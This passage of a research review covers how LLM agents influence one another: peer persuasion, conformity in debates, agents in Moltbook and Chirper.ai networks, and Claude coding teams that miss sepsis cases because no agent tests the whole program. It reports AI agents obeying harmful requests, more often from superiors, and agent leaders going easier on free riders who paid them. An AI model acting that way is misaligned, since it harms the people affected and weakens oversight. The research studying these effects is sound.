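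Five honest peers raised GPT-4o's score on hard science and engineering questions from 47% to 54%. When two of the five were opposing peers, it scored 48%, so their bad advice cancelled most of the benefit of consulting peers but left GPT-4o no worse off than when it answered alone.

More capable opponents usually lowered accuracy further. A Qwen2.5 7B delegate facing three opponents scored 30% on exam questions when the opponents used the same model and 23% when they used Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues call this effect perceived expertise, but the delegate was never told which model had written an opinion. A simpler explanation is that more capable models write better arguments.

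Opponents from the delegate's own family were often especially persuasive. A Gemma 3 12B delegate scored 28% against three GPT-4o opponents and 23% against three copies of itself, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. But Claude 3.5 Haiku opponents lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score about as much as copies of Qwen did.

On the questions in the table, lengthening a single opponent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs also lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy, from 91% to 81%. Ko and colleagues suggest that a verbose peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of opponents. That seems too strong, because adding a second opponent with a one-sentence argument lowered accuracy from 91% to 73%. On exam questions, the longer argument lowered this model's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every subject. Three paragraphs can also contain more reasons than one sentence, so the test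 doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The effect of argument style depended on the model. Ko and colleagues had three opponents stress their own credibility, present formal evidence or appeal to emotion. None of these styles lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B much more than neutral opponents did. For Qwen2.5 14B, appeals to credibility and to evidence lowered accuracy in every exam subject, and all three styles lowered it by up to seven points on passages that left the answer open. The comparison may understate the effect of style, because the neutral opponents were also told to be persuasive, and one of their prompts allowed them to rely on "fake authority".

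### Requests from a superior

A delegate may also deal with agents that outrank it. In the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) reported that lower-status agents in simulated conversations are more likely to follow harmful requests. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) measured a similar effect in six models. They gave two agents unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had one make a request that a model should refuse.

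Depending on the model, agents complied with 5.2 to 8.1% of requests from a subordinate and 7.4 to 11.5% of requests from a superior. The difference within each model was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. The exact sizes are uncertain because another table in the same paper lists a difference of 1.1 points instead of 2.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.8 instead of 3.4 for Qwen2.5 7B. A model judged which replies counted as compliance, and human raters agreed with it only about 80% of the time. Some of the requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke.

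A prompt that described the effect and asked the agent not to show it reduced GPT-5's compliance to 0.3% or less, whoever made the request. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 6.8% of superiors' requests. The prompt may have worked on GPT-5 mainly as a reminder to refuse unsafe requests, since it nearly eliminated compliance with subordinates too.

Obedience of this kind isn't conformity, because the agent sees no peer doing what the superior asks. Rank may matter less when agents differ in ability. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the less capable of two models deferred in 78% of trials, regardless of its assigned status.

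### Debates on contested topics

Agents can also influence one another on questions with no right answer. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 2,600 simulated debates on five topics, including basic income and the death penalty. Agents argued for assigned sides. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o agent picked the speaker it found most persuasive.

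When two speakers opposed a third of equal ability, the neutral agent sided with the pair between 58% and 72% of the time, depending on the condition. Choi and colleagues treat this as conformity to the majority, but an agent that picked one of the three speakers at random would side with the pair 67% of the time, so the figures show no clear pull toward the majority. Their finding that support for the larger side grew when it outnumbered the other by four or eight to one has the same problem, because random picks would favor that side 80% and 89% of the time.

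The speakers' ability had a much clearer effect. A single speaker running on a larger model beat two running on a smaller one in 58% of turns when arguing against the motion and 66% when arguing for it, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. This agrees with Ko and colleagues' finding that more capable opponents sway a delegate more, but it is hardly a failing here, because the neutral agent's job was to find the most persuasive speaker.

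### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Many teams of agents divide up a job instead of arguing over one answer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one. They shared files but couldn't send one another messages.

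In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. There were 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. The lowest possible average cost was then

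(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A second task, recommending 50 news articles, created a similar conflict because the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation. This table shows how far the ordinary team fell below a single agent, and how much it gained from the most successful remedy, a safety lead combined with a written safety specification. All figures are in percentage points:

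| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | Sepsis: gain from remedy | News: team's shortfall | News: gain from remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. So developers can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

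Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis shortfall to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points.

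The same adjustment reduced the average difference on the news task only from 12 points to 10, so most of that shortfall needs another explanation. Even the sepsis result is not firm evidence of cause, because the researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

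"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be too specific a name. A coder that never runs the whole program might be assuming that another agent will, or it might just be doing the part it received. The transcripts show some agents noticing harm and leaving the repair to others, but in many teams no agent noticed the harm. On average, some agent noticed it in only 27% of ordinary sepsis teams.

This failure is different from conformity. Agents that copy an accepted cheat follow a peer's example, but the sepsis program could miss patients if each agent kept to its own part, without any of them changing its mind to match another's. A group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points and Opus 4.7's by 16, and hardly changed the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If peer pressure were the main problem, letting the agents talk would probably have made it worse.

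The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Appointing a lead alone raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. Teams with a lead tested and repaired the program more often, which accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work alone added 15 points, with almost no change in testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

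Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. One likely reason is that a reviewer could only approve one coder's part or ask for changes, while the lead could fix the problem wherever it was. Another is that when eight agents share a duty, it is still unclear which of them should act.

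The lead was less effective on the news task, adding only 1.5 points by itself, compared with 5.3 for the specification and 8.5 for the two together. Teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects such as getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above a single agent's, though teams of most other models had smaller shortfalls to begin with.

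A higher safety score isn't always better. Mythos Preview teams with both a lead and a specification caught more sepsis cases than a single agent did, but a program can get a perfect safety score by treating every patient, at four times the permitted cost.

### What agent social networks can show

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months. De Marzo and Garcia also worked on the experiment in which groups of agents chose between two letters, but this study measures something different.

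Its subject is the overall pattern of activity. As on human networks, a few posts attract a large share of the comments, and interest in a post fades quickly with age. Discussions grow wider but rarely deeper, because most comments reply directly to the post. Upvotes also grow more slowly than comments:

average upvotes ∝ comments^0.79

A post with twice as many comments therefore has about 73% more upvotes, while on Reddit it would have roughly twice as many.

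None of these measurements shows an agent changing its view to match its peers. Agents might engage with a popular post because others did, but the site can also rank posts by votes, which makes popular posts easier to find. Agents with similar training might also like the same posts without influencing one another.

Each agent also acts on instructions from the person who created it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to verify that an account was acting autonomously. Fifty accounts that agree may all be following one person's instructions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, but that description leaves out the people who write the agents' instructions.

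*MoltNet* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence by following 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. They also converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies. The order of these events is consistent with influence, but there are other possible explanations. A divisive topic would produce hostility both early and late, and creators may send agents with similar instructions to the same communities.

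The best evidence of influence on a network comes from Chirper.ai, an older site where agents post short messages as people do on X. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, collected a year of its data from May 2023, and their main analysis covers about 20,000 agents. Each week, a model scored how masculine or feminine each agent's language was. The researchers then modelled the change in an agent's score since the previous week:

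change = φ × own previous score + γ × average previous score of the agents it follows + agent effect + week effect + error

A positive γ means that an agent's language tends to move toward that of the agents it follows. The agent effect accounts for stable differences between agents, including those due to the creator's original description, and the week effect accounts for anything that changed all agents' language at once. Fadaei and colleagues found evidence of this influence, and also found that agents preferred to follow others whose language already resembled their own. They used a second estimation method to avoid mistaking this preference for influence.

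Other causes are still possible. If a topic such as football spread through one part of the network, the agents there might all start to use more masculine language without copying one another's style. Chirper.ai therefore provides moderate evidence that agents pick up a writing style from those they follow, but it doesn't show that they adopt the same beliefs or actions. The Moltbook studies can't distinguish copying from shared training or human direction.

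### Design choices with evidence behind them

Good evidence supports having agents answer privately before they see each other's answers. The main benefit is that their agreement stays informative. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, unanimous answers were far more reliable when agents had worked separately. But a private first answer doesn't protect the final one. The agents tested by Qu and colleagues could see their own first answers and still abandoned most of the correct ones when the group unanimously disagreed. A system should therefore store first answers where discussion can't alter them. A delegate could then give its user its first answer and disclose that it changed that answer after hearing from its peers. Ko and colleagues didn't test this, so how much it would help is a guess.

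The case for mixing models is weaker. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, and Ko and colleagues' results suggest that a delegate is often better at resisting peers from another model family than peers from its own. But Hu's mixed group was less accurate than its best member, and in Choi and colleagues' debates one stronger speaker outweighed two weaker ones. A group with one much stronger model may follow that model and lose the benefit of mixing. Models of similar ability from different developers seem a better choice, though none of these studies tested that directly.

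Limiting what agents see of their peers can help or hurt, depending on what the limit hides. Arbitrary group labels are easy to remove, and agents respond to them even though the labels are unrelated to who is right. Capping the length of each opinion would keep one peer from dominating by writing more, but it could also cut short a correct explanation. The filters tested so far for bad advice have also blocked much of the good advice, so designers can't rely on them. Agents also need access to the work. The sepsis teams often failed because nobody examined the finished program, and hiding the coders' parts from one another would have made its faults harder to find.

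For teams that divide up a job, appointing a named safety lead with a written specification has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes only from Claude models. It also concentrates authority in one agent. Vijjini and colleagues found that agents comply somewhat more with harmful requests from a superior, and the leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's games went easier on free riders who had offered them payments. If every agent can read the specification, the others can at least check the lead's decisions against it.
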